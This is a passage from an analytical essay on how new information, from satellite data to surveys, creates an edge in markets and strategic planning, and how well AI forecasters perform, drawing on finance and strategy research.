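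Several years is long compared with the headline-trading strategy, which faded in under three. One reason may be that a seller can limit who gets the data. Competing traders with the same information make less in total than one would alone, so a seller can earn more by having few customers. Huang, Xiong and Yang (2019), in *Skill Acquisition and Data Sales*, show that a seller with accurate data does best by adding noise to it, so that less of the information leaks out through prices. Nobody can ration a public filing this way. The buyer's advantage may last longer as a result, but the seller takes a large share of the profit.

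New data can also reduce the value of information that other investors gather in person. *Displaced by Big Data?* (Bonelli and Foucault, 2024) measured stock picking by about 4,000 US mutual funds from 2009 to 2020. For each share a fund held, it took the share's weight in the fund minus its weight in the market, and multiplied the difference by the share's later return after removing the effect of the overall market. If a fund had 3% of its money in a share that made up 1% of the market, and the share did 10% better than expected, the fund's stock picking earned it 0.2 percentage points.

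After RS Metrics began covering a retailer, this measure fell by 0.11 percentage points a year relative to the funds' other shares. A fund's total advantage is the sum over all its shares, so a fund holding five covered retailers would have lost about half a percentage point a year. The fall was about four times as large for funds based near a retailer's headquarters or main stores. Their managers were best placed to visit the stores themselves, and satellite data apparently gave other investors much of the same information. The number of funds holding a covered share dropped by about 20%, while more funds bought similar shares that RS Metrics didn't cover.

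Bonelli and Foucault conclude that what local managers knew mostly overlapped with what the satellites showed. If the managers had instead known about something that satellites can't see, such as a retailer's plans for new products, the car counts would have removed one source of uncertainty and let them bet more confidently on the rest. Bonelli and Foucault couldn't see which funds had bought the data, so the average fall includes some funds that probably gained from it.

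### Cloudy weeks in the oil market

RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover, so something else about those retailers might explain the changes in their share prices. *Eye in the sky* (Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, 2019) avoided this problem by using cloud cover. Many US oil tanks have roofs that float on the oil, and a satellite can estimate how full a tank is from the shadow its wall casts on the roof, unless clouds block the view.

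The US government usually announces the country's oil inventories on Wednesday mornings. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the announcements that followed cloudy weeks with those that followed clear weeks, based on cloud cover over ten places that together hold about a third of US storage capacity. They counted a week as cloudy only if even its clearest day was fairly cloudy, which was true of about a quarter of weeks from 2014 to 2018.

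After cloudy weeks, an unexpectedly large rise in inventories (one standard deviation) lowered the oil price by 0.51% to 0.55%. After clear weeks, the same surprise lowered it by only 0.05% to 0.10%, too little to distinguish from zero. From 2007 to 2011, when few traders used satellite data, clouds made no difference. This is strong evidence that from 2014 to 2018, traders with satellite estimates were moving the price before the government published its figure.

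It is less clear how they managed it. One leading provider's estimates were wrong by 26 million barrels on average, although US inventories usually change by only a few million barrels in a week. The estimates could still have been useful if most of the error stayed the same from week to week, because the estimated changes would then have been accurate. Traders may also have had better estimates from other providers. The study measures price movements rather than traders' profits, but a trader who bought satellite data and then waited for the announcement would have had little left to gain.

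Oil prices probably reflected satellite data more fully than retailers' share prices did because the oil market is much larger. Several companies were selling estimates of the same number, and a fund could bet a lot of money on it.

### Better forecasts for next year, worse for five years ahead

Most alternative data describe the present, such as how many people are shopping this week. Dessaint and colleagues asked whether such cheap information would draw analysts' attention away from the distant future. For each analyst, they measured how much of the variation in companies' actual earnings the analyst's forecasts explained. That share rose from about 60% in 2000 to about 70% by 2017 for forecasts one year ahead, but fell from about 40% to 30% for forecasts five years ahead.

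Many other things changed over those years, so Dessaint and colleagues also studied StockTwits, a social network for investors that started in 2009. Analysts who covered companies that attracted more followers there became better at forecasting less than a year ahead and worse at forecasting more than two years ahead. The effect was stronger for analysts who covered many companies and so had less time for each.

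But StockTwits posts are free to read, so this second test is better evidence about analysts' attention than about newly gathered data. An AI forecaster might not have to divide its attention, since its owner can run one copy on next quarter's sales and another on the company's research programme. The second copy would still have a much smaller amount of recent data to work with.

### Insiders on prediction markets

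Some traders know the answer because of their job. According to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026), a soldier faces charges of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts that would pay out if Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, was captured. If he held the contracts until they paid out, he bought them for an average of about 8 cents or less each. A careful reader of the news might have thought that price too low, but could hardly have been confident enough to stake $33,000 on it.

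An employee of the accounting firm KPMG also faces charges, according to Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026). Other cases are less clear. In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). A few small winning bets are weak evidence of a leak, because someone will usually have bet on the winner in a market with many candidates.

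These cases show that an AI forecaster can read the public evidence sensibly and still lose to insiders. If it had sold the Maduro contracts at 8 cents, it would have lost 92 cents on each one. We can't estimate from these cases what inside information earns on average, because insiders who lost money or bet modestly rarely attract attention.

Trading on better information is not in itself illegal. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that event contracts on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fall under the Commodity Exchange Act. Broadly, the CFTC's rules forbid trading on important non-public information that the trader obtained by deception or had a duty not to use. Federal employees also may not trade on non-public information from their work. A forecaster who counts cars from a public road therefore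 runs much less legal risk than one who persuades a store manager to reveal confidential sales figures.

The limits on insider trading in prediction markets are still developing. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes the markets' own race to stop it. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission was also monitoring these markets, and that contracts on company earnings had raised questions about federal oversight.

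### When a $1,000 signal is worth buying

A forecaster who wants to gather new information legally has to decide whether it will earn back its cost. In the earlier 70-cent example, a private signal that was right 70% of the time moved the probability to 84% or 50% and was worth 16.8 cents a contract. If the signal costs $1,000, she needs to trade about 6,000 contracts at that price to break even, tying up about $3,200 on average.

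In practice, her own orders would move the price. Suppose other traders are willing to trade 1,000 contracts at each whole cent. If the signal is favourable, she buys until the price reaches 84 cents and expects to make about $1,120. If it is unfavourable, she sells until the price falls to 51 cents and expects to make $2,100. Weighting each profit by its probability makes the signal worth about $1,530, or about $1,290 after Kalshi's fees. In a market with a tenth as many contracts on offer, it would be worth about $129, too little to justify paying $1,000 for it.

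Real markets are often this small. In the 24 House districts on Kalshi in 2024, trading averaged less than $10,000 a district. Someone who paid $1,000 for a poll in a district with average trading would have needed to win more than a tenth of the money traded there to break even.

A new observation may therefore earn more than a better reading of public information before costs, but less after them. In the same market, with the price at 60 cents, reading the public signal correctly would earn a forecaster about $395 after fees, or $387 after the $8 she spent on the reading. The private signal would earn $1,290 but leave her only about $290 after costs. At 70 cents, reading the public signal earns nothing, while the private signal still leaves her about $290.

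If the private signal were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth about $400 before fees, roughly a quarter of what the stronger signal is worth, because she would make less on each contract and trade fewer of them. Cheap but unreliable observations may therefore not be worth collecting, even in fairly large markets.

### Which tasks give an AI new information

Most tests of AI forecasters have used programs that gather information only by reading, but AI is not limited to reading. Simonian describes agents that plan work in several steps and interact directly with outside data sources and trading systems. With a payment card and a telephone line, such an agent could buy data or call people.

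Whether it then has new information depends on where the facts come from, not on how much work the agent does:

| What the program does | New observation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes and compares 1,000 public earnings calls | No | The companies had already made the facts public |
| Counts cars in a free satellite image | No | The image was public, and counting is processing |
| Buys a private data set | Yes | Someone paid to collect it, though other buyers may have it too |
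| Telephones 200 shops to ask what has sold out | Yes | Nobody had recorded the answers |
| Pays for a survey of real customers | Yes | The customers' answers did not exist before |
| Has a language model answer the survey as if it were the customers | No | The answers come from text the model has already learned from |

RS Metrics charged a combined price for acquisition, which is taking the satellite picture, and processing, which is finding the cars in it. Better image analysis could make the counting almost free, but investors would still have to pay for the satellite.

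AI can also reduce the cost of gathering information when most of the work is talking to people. Suppose a local ballot measure is equally likely to have 52% or 48% support, and a program telephones voters at random. The majority view among about 170 answers would match the result 70% of the time. At $20 an answer, the survey would cost about $3,400, too much for a market where a signal of that quality is worth $1,290. If the program could get answers for $2 each, the survey would cost about $340 and be well worth doing.

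These prices are invented, and the calculation assumes that the people who answer are typical. If their support for the measure differed from other voters' by two percentage points in an unknown direction, the survey would often show an exact tie, whichever side was ahead. Even with a million calls, it would be right only 75% of the time. Cheap calls reduce random error, but they don't help reach people who refuse to talk to a machine.

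### What stays expensive when analysis is cheap

Some information depends on access that a program can't easily get. Simonian expects language models to leave hedge funds with several advantages, including private data, privileged access to company managers and relationships built over decades. A supplier who talks to one analyst she has known for ten years may not answer an unfamiliar program. If hundreds of programs start calling, she may stop answering altogether. Traders who already have good contacts would then gain from cheap AI, because they could use it to analyse what they hear.

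Satellites and other sensors remain limited too. RS Metrics covered only 58% of the average retailer's stores, partly because each customer gets limited time on a satellite and the operator has to point the camera at each place. The satellites also passed over only once a day, between late morning and early afternoon, and could not photograph underground car parks. Better software can't count cars that weren't photographed, and radar, which works through clouds, costs money.

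People can also give false answers. A shop manager who knows that her answer will affect a bet has a reason to lie, or to place the bet herself. Checking her answer against other sources adds to the expense, and a program that traded on every answer without checking could lose money faster than one that made no calls.

Gathering information may earn less even as it gets cheaper. Shimao found that traders with better AI rely less on their private clues, so they would pay less for new ones. And if every forecaster could run the same $340 survey, the market price would soon reflect the results. Information that others couldn't copy quickly would give a longer-lasting advantage.

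Past observations are often of this kind. The car-park strategy compared each store with the same store a year earlier, so a new competitor would have to buy old images or spend a year taking its own before it could make a forecast.

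## What follows for strategic foresight

Companies also act on forecasts, but they mostly buy land, patents, machinery and other companies rather than shares. Choosing what to buy is part of strategic foresight, which means anticipating developments to choose an organisation's long-term course. Barney (1986) pointed out in *Strategic Factor Markets* that even an excellent plan earns nothing extra if the company pays full value for what the plan requires. When all the bidders expect the same future, competition raises the price to about that value. A company can therefore do unusually well only through luck or more accurate expectations than its rivals.

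### When every bidder has the same forecast

Suppose several companies want the same warehouse site. It is worth $12 million to any of them if a container terminal opens nearby, and $8 million if not. If they all think the chances are even, the site sells for $10 million. A company whose AI correctly puts the chance at 80% knows the site is worth $11.2 million on average, so it can expect to gain $1.2 million by buying it.

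If one other bidder has an equally good AI, the two will bid the price up to $11.2 million and the seller will get the whole gain. Bidders fare worse here than traders do in Kyle's model of share trading, where two traders with the same information still make nearly as much between them as one would alone. A trader can keep the price down by buying fewer shares, but a bidder for a single site has to outbid the rival or lose the site.

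Barney thought companies could get ahead of each other by analysing their own skills and capabilities, but didn't expect them to do so by analysing their competitive environment. He was probably too pessimistic about analysing the environment, since investors have missed a lot in public company reports. His pessimism should become more accurate as companies adopt similar AI. Smelser (2026) reports in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* that Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan, expects companies to compete instead on how they use AI's predictions and on what data they own.

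The warehouse example shows why a company's knowledge of itself is valuable. Suppose the site is equally likely to be worth $1 million more or $1 million less to one bidder than to the others, depending on whether it suits that company's delivery routes. If the company doesn't check, it values the site at $11.2 million like everyone else and gains nothing. If it checks, it buys only when the site suits its routes, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $1 million, and the check is worth $500,000. Rivals with the same AI can't compete this gain away, because they don't have those routes. A later paper, also called *Strategic factor markets*, shows that companies whose existing resources go unusually well with a new one can profit even when everyone has the same expectations.

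*Strategic Factor Market Intelligence* (Makadok and Barney, 2001) models what kinds of information a company should gather before it bids for a resource. The best mix depends on how uncertain the resource's value is, how rare and hard to copy the resource is, how well rivals can see what the company already owns, and how good the company is at gathering and processing information. Cheap AI changes the last of these for every company. In the warehouse example, it makes research on the terminal almost worthless to a bidder, because the other bidders will have done it too. The check on delivery routes is still worth as much as before.

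Companies also can't buy everything they need. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, objected to Barney that companies build their most important assets, such as a reputation for reliability, over time. Building such an asset quickly usually costs more, so a company that acts early on a good forecast may keep its lead for years after its rivals get the same forecast.

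A shared forecast can still be very useful. If ten ports learn that a storm is coming, each can save its cranes, and none benefits less because the others also know. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* proposes designing AI forecasting systems to produce this kind of information as a public good. Governments should find this especially attractive, because they rarely need to know more than a competitor about next year's floods or hospital admissions.

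### Most planning questions have no price

Trading profits are limited because market prices already reflect what people know, but few planning questions have such a price. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) classified only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket as potentially useful to anyone besides bettors. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi was on sports. Among markets that could help people interpret economic news, 85% of the money was on US interest rates, which older financial markets already forecast.

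In 2021, Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, but they attracted only about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price in one market implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and they did. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the prices. An AI forecast of hospital admissions would be useful if it improved on what the hospital would otherwise believe, even if it couldn't beat a well-informed market.

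Planners may ignore even accurate forecasts. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but the article's author, its former chief technology officer, thinks they have had minimal effect on institutions. The author now runs FutureSearch, and so has a commercial interest in the article's suggestion that AI will do better. But AI does have an advantage over a market price, because planners can ask it follow-up questions.

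### Predicting which ventures will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested AI on a business question without a market price. They chose 30 US technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the AI models' training ended. A language model summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out the project's name, the site's name and the amount raised so far.

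Nineteen language models then read the summaries two at a time and predicted which project would raise more. Each model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and its choices produced a ranking. Each of 346 managers compared three of the same pairs. Three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital also ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without any technology. Csaszar and colleagues registered all the predictions before they knew the outcomes.

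The table compares the best model with the people. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would average 0.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three experts | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
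| Weakest of the three experts | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The paper also gives the best expert's accuracy as about 60% in places, but 67% fits the correlation better. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but the gap between Gemini and the best expert is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and picking the top scorer inflates its result. Still, four versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not a fluke.

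The last column depends almost entirely on two projects, a finger-worn computer controller and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised $911,000, or 78% of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers' ranking did well on this measure because its top five included both, although the rest of the ranking was hardly better than chance.

The simple rule of ranking all physical products above all software, in random order within each group, would also have done better than the people. Going by the categories and totals that Csaszar and colleagues list, 13 of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The physical product raised more in 87% of the pairs that had one of each. On average, the rule would have put 69% of all pairs in the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.54.

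This rule also works on a second set of 26 projects that Csaszar and colleagues used to retest the models, which matters because such rules are easy to find with hindsight. It would have ordered 67% of pairs in that set correctly, with a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.63 for Gemini and 0.69 for the strongest version of GPT-5. A good part of the models' lead over people may come from knowing that people who back technology projects online prefer gadgets to apps. That is public knowledge rather than deep foresight, but most of the managers seem not to have used it, and an investor who did would have chosen better.

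Adding human judgement didn't help. Averaging the best expert's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Equal weights may give a weaker forecast too much influence, but the correlations in the paper imply that even the best weights would have raised the combined figure only to about 0.74.

The experiment was narrower than real planning. A real investor could have seen how much each project had raised so far, which is probably a better guide than any summary. The results also came within weeks and did not depend on how competitors reacted or how well the investor managed the project afterwards.

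### What would happen if

AI also does nearly as well as professionals on ordinary forecasting questions, though four of the ten professionals in Metaculus's summer tournament still beat every individual bot (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Good Judgment objects that benchmarks contain too few of the questions its clients ask, which are about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data. It says language models haven't matched its superforecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small.

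Planners often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the election. Prediction markets rarely offer them, partly because the exchange has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. An AI will answer any number of them. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around November 2025, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The experts he spoke to expected steady improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

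Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a planner's question. Suppose a company wants to know whether opening a plant would cause a shortage of skilled workers in a region that has a 40% chance of an economic boom. The plant would raise the chance of a shortage by 10 percentage points either way, from 60% to 70% in a boom and from 10% to 20% otherwise.

But companies tend to build when business is good. If this company would build in 80% of booms and 20% of other cases, the correct conditional forecasts are a 56% chance of a shortage if it builds and 17% if it doesn't. Most of that difference comes from the boom, so a manager who attributed all of it to the plant would overestimate the plant's effect almost fourfold.

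The remedy is to ask about each case separately, with and without a boom. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. Alexander writes that at least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Someone still has to think of the right factors. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test AI on causal questions using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the result. The test will show whether AI can tell the types of question apart, although the gap between them may differ in the real world.

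### Distant events, rare events and AI itself

A factory may run for 30 years, but AI has no long record of forecasting that far ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives two reasons why people who are good at short-term forecasting might do worse over long periods. They get little practice at long-term forecasts because the answers take years to arrive. They may also have learned that things change more slowly than people expect, a rule that works for next month but perhaps not for the next decade. Testing an AI on old questions would risk look-ahead bias. An older Open Philanthropy study of Metaculus questions about AI progress found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead, but a factory may run for much longer than two years.

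Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check, because the events seldom happen. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophes every week. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) mentions, for comparison, that experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A forecaster would need to forecast about 1,000 unrelated events, each with a 0.3% chance, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

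Brier scores barely penalize large relative errors in small probabilities. If a flood has a 0.3% chance of destroying a $100 million factory in a given year, a forecaster who says 3% worsens their expected score by only 0.0007. But the expected annual loss is $300,000 at 0.3% and $3 million at 3%, so a flood barrier that costs $1 million a year is worth buying only if the higher estimate is right. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is therefore very little help to the factory's owner in deciding whether to buy the barrier.

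Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This miss alone is weak evidence, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, as they would if they had learned from short-term questions to expect slow change.

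Some experts don't think AI is an exception, and some people have forecast it well. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo thinks forecasters who got AI's capabilities right did so largely by taking steady trends on graphs seriously, and that this method works poorly for politics. A company whose plans depend on AI should therefore consider both the trends and the forecasts, and prepare for faster progress than the forecasters expect.

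### Choosing a factory site

Suppose a company that makes heat pumps for US customers has to choose between building a factory in Ohio and one in northern Mexico. Over the factory's life, Mexico would be worth $20 million more than Ohio if the United States keeps tariffs low, and $30 million less if it imposes a high tariff. If p is the chance of a high tariff, Mexico is the better choice when

20(1 − p) > 30p

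which means when p is below 40%.

If the managers think the chance is 25%, they will build in Mexico. Suppose an AI forecaster studies the history of trade policy, draft laws and the statements of both parties, and estimates 55%. If 55% is right, Mexico is worth $7.5 million less than Ohio on average, so the forecast saves the company that much. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because Ohio is the better choice at any probability above 40%. If the AI had estimated 35%, the company would have built in Mexico anyway and gained nothing from the forecast.

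The company needs many other estimates, and the best source depends on whether a good price exists and whether anyone has published the relevant facts:

| What the company needs to know | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, exchange rates and the price of copper | Financial market prices | Well-funded traders compete to forecast them, and the company can often lock them in |
| Tariffs over the next few months | Prediction market prices, checked by an AI | Asterisk counted 196 markets on tariff policy, with $144 million traded |
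| Tariffs, building rules and demand over many years | An AI forecaster | Little or no trading, but plenty of public documents |
| The risk of a flood | An engineer's survey and insurers' quotes | Too rare for anyone's forecasting record to be much help |
| Whether the local power grid can supply the factory on time | A new study | Nobody has published the answer |
| Whether enough skilled workers would take the jobs | A local survey | The answers don't exist until someone asks |

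A company that can agree today on a price for next year's copper should usually plan on that price, even though market prices include a reward for taking risk and so aren't pure forecasts. If its AI predicts a higher price and the company stocks up, it is betting against professional copper traders, and all the reasons to doubt that AI can beat markets without new information apply.

The new engineering study may be the best use of the company's money. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the grid connection in Ohio will be two years late, which would cost $25 million. This risk cuts Ohio's average advantage over Mexico from $7.5 million to $2.5 million, so the company would still choose Ohio. If the study could show whether the connection will be late, the company could build in Mexico if so. Its average gain over always building in Mexico would then be $6 million instead of $2.5 million,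 so the study is worth up to $3.5 million. Even a study that was wrong one time in five would be worth $1.6 million.

Trading on a private signal in a small prediction market might earn about a thousand dollars, because few people will take the other side of the bet. The value of the grid study depends on the size of the factory, and the company can gain from it without anyone else losing. Rivals are unlikely to pay for the study, since they have no plans to build there.

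The tariff forecast is different, because rivals can buy it too. If three of them also choose Ohio, land and labor there will cost more than the company expected. The company should therefore ask its AI what would happen if its competitors acted on the same forecast. The answer may be less reliable than the tariff forecast, because the question is conditional.

The company also needs more than a probability from its forecaster. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and what the alternatives are. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, but the factory example supports his argument. If the 55% depends mainly on one election, the company might do better to rent a factory until the election is over.

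### Theories that go against the evidence

Someone had to think of the two sites and the product in the factory example. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that coming up with such options is the more important part of strategy and that AI is poorly suited to it. In their view, AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory that the data don't support and then run experiments that produce new data. A company with its own theory can see value in resources that its rivals overlook, which is one way to get the better expectations that Barney said it needs.

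The main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, also thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. But in 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". In 1903, after Samuel Langley's attempt failed, the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

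Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief was correct, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are deluded. A company with ten bold theories and money for two still needs a way to choose. Csaszar and colleagues reply that their results concern this kind of choice, between ideas that people have already had. They accept that Kickstarter may be an easy case, because the information is standardized and the results come quickly. They also accept that their results don't refute Felin and Holweg.

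A company can accept a pessimistic forecast and still pursue a project, as long as it doesn't stake everything on success. For example, if an invention has a 5% chance of earning $100 million, a $1 million experiment that would show whether it will succeed is well worth running.

The claim that AI can only imitate looks weaker than it did in 2024. De Neufville used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind after they solved important open problems in mathematics. However, a company has to test a theory about customers or machines in the world, and can't check it on paper the way a mathematician checks a proof.

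The Wrights' theory was useful partly because it helped them decide what to measure. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested dozens of wing shapes. Someone who had read everything in print that year would have had good reason to bet against them, but would have lacked their measurements.
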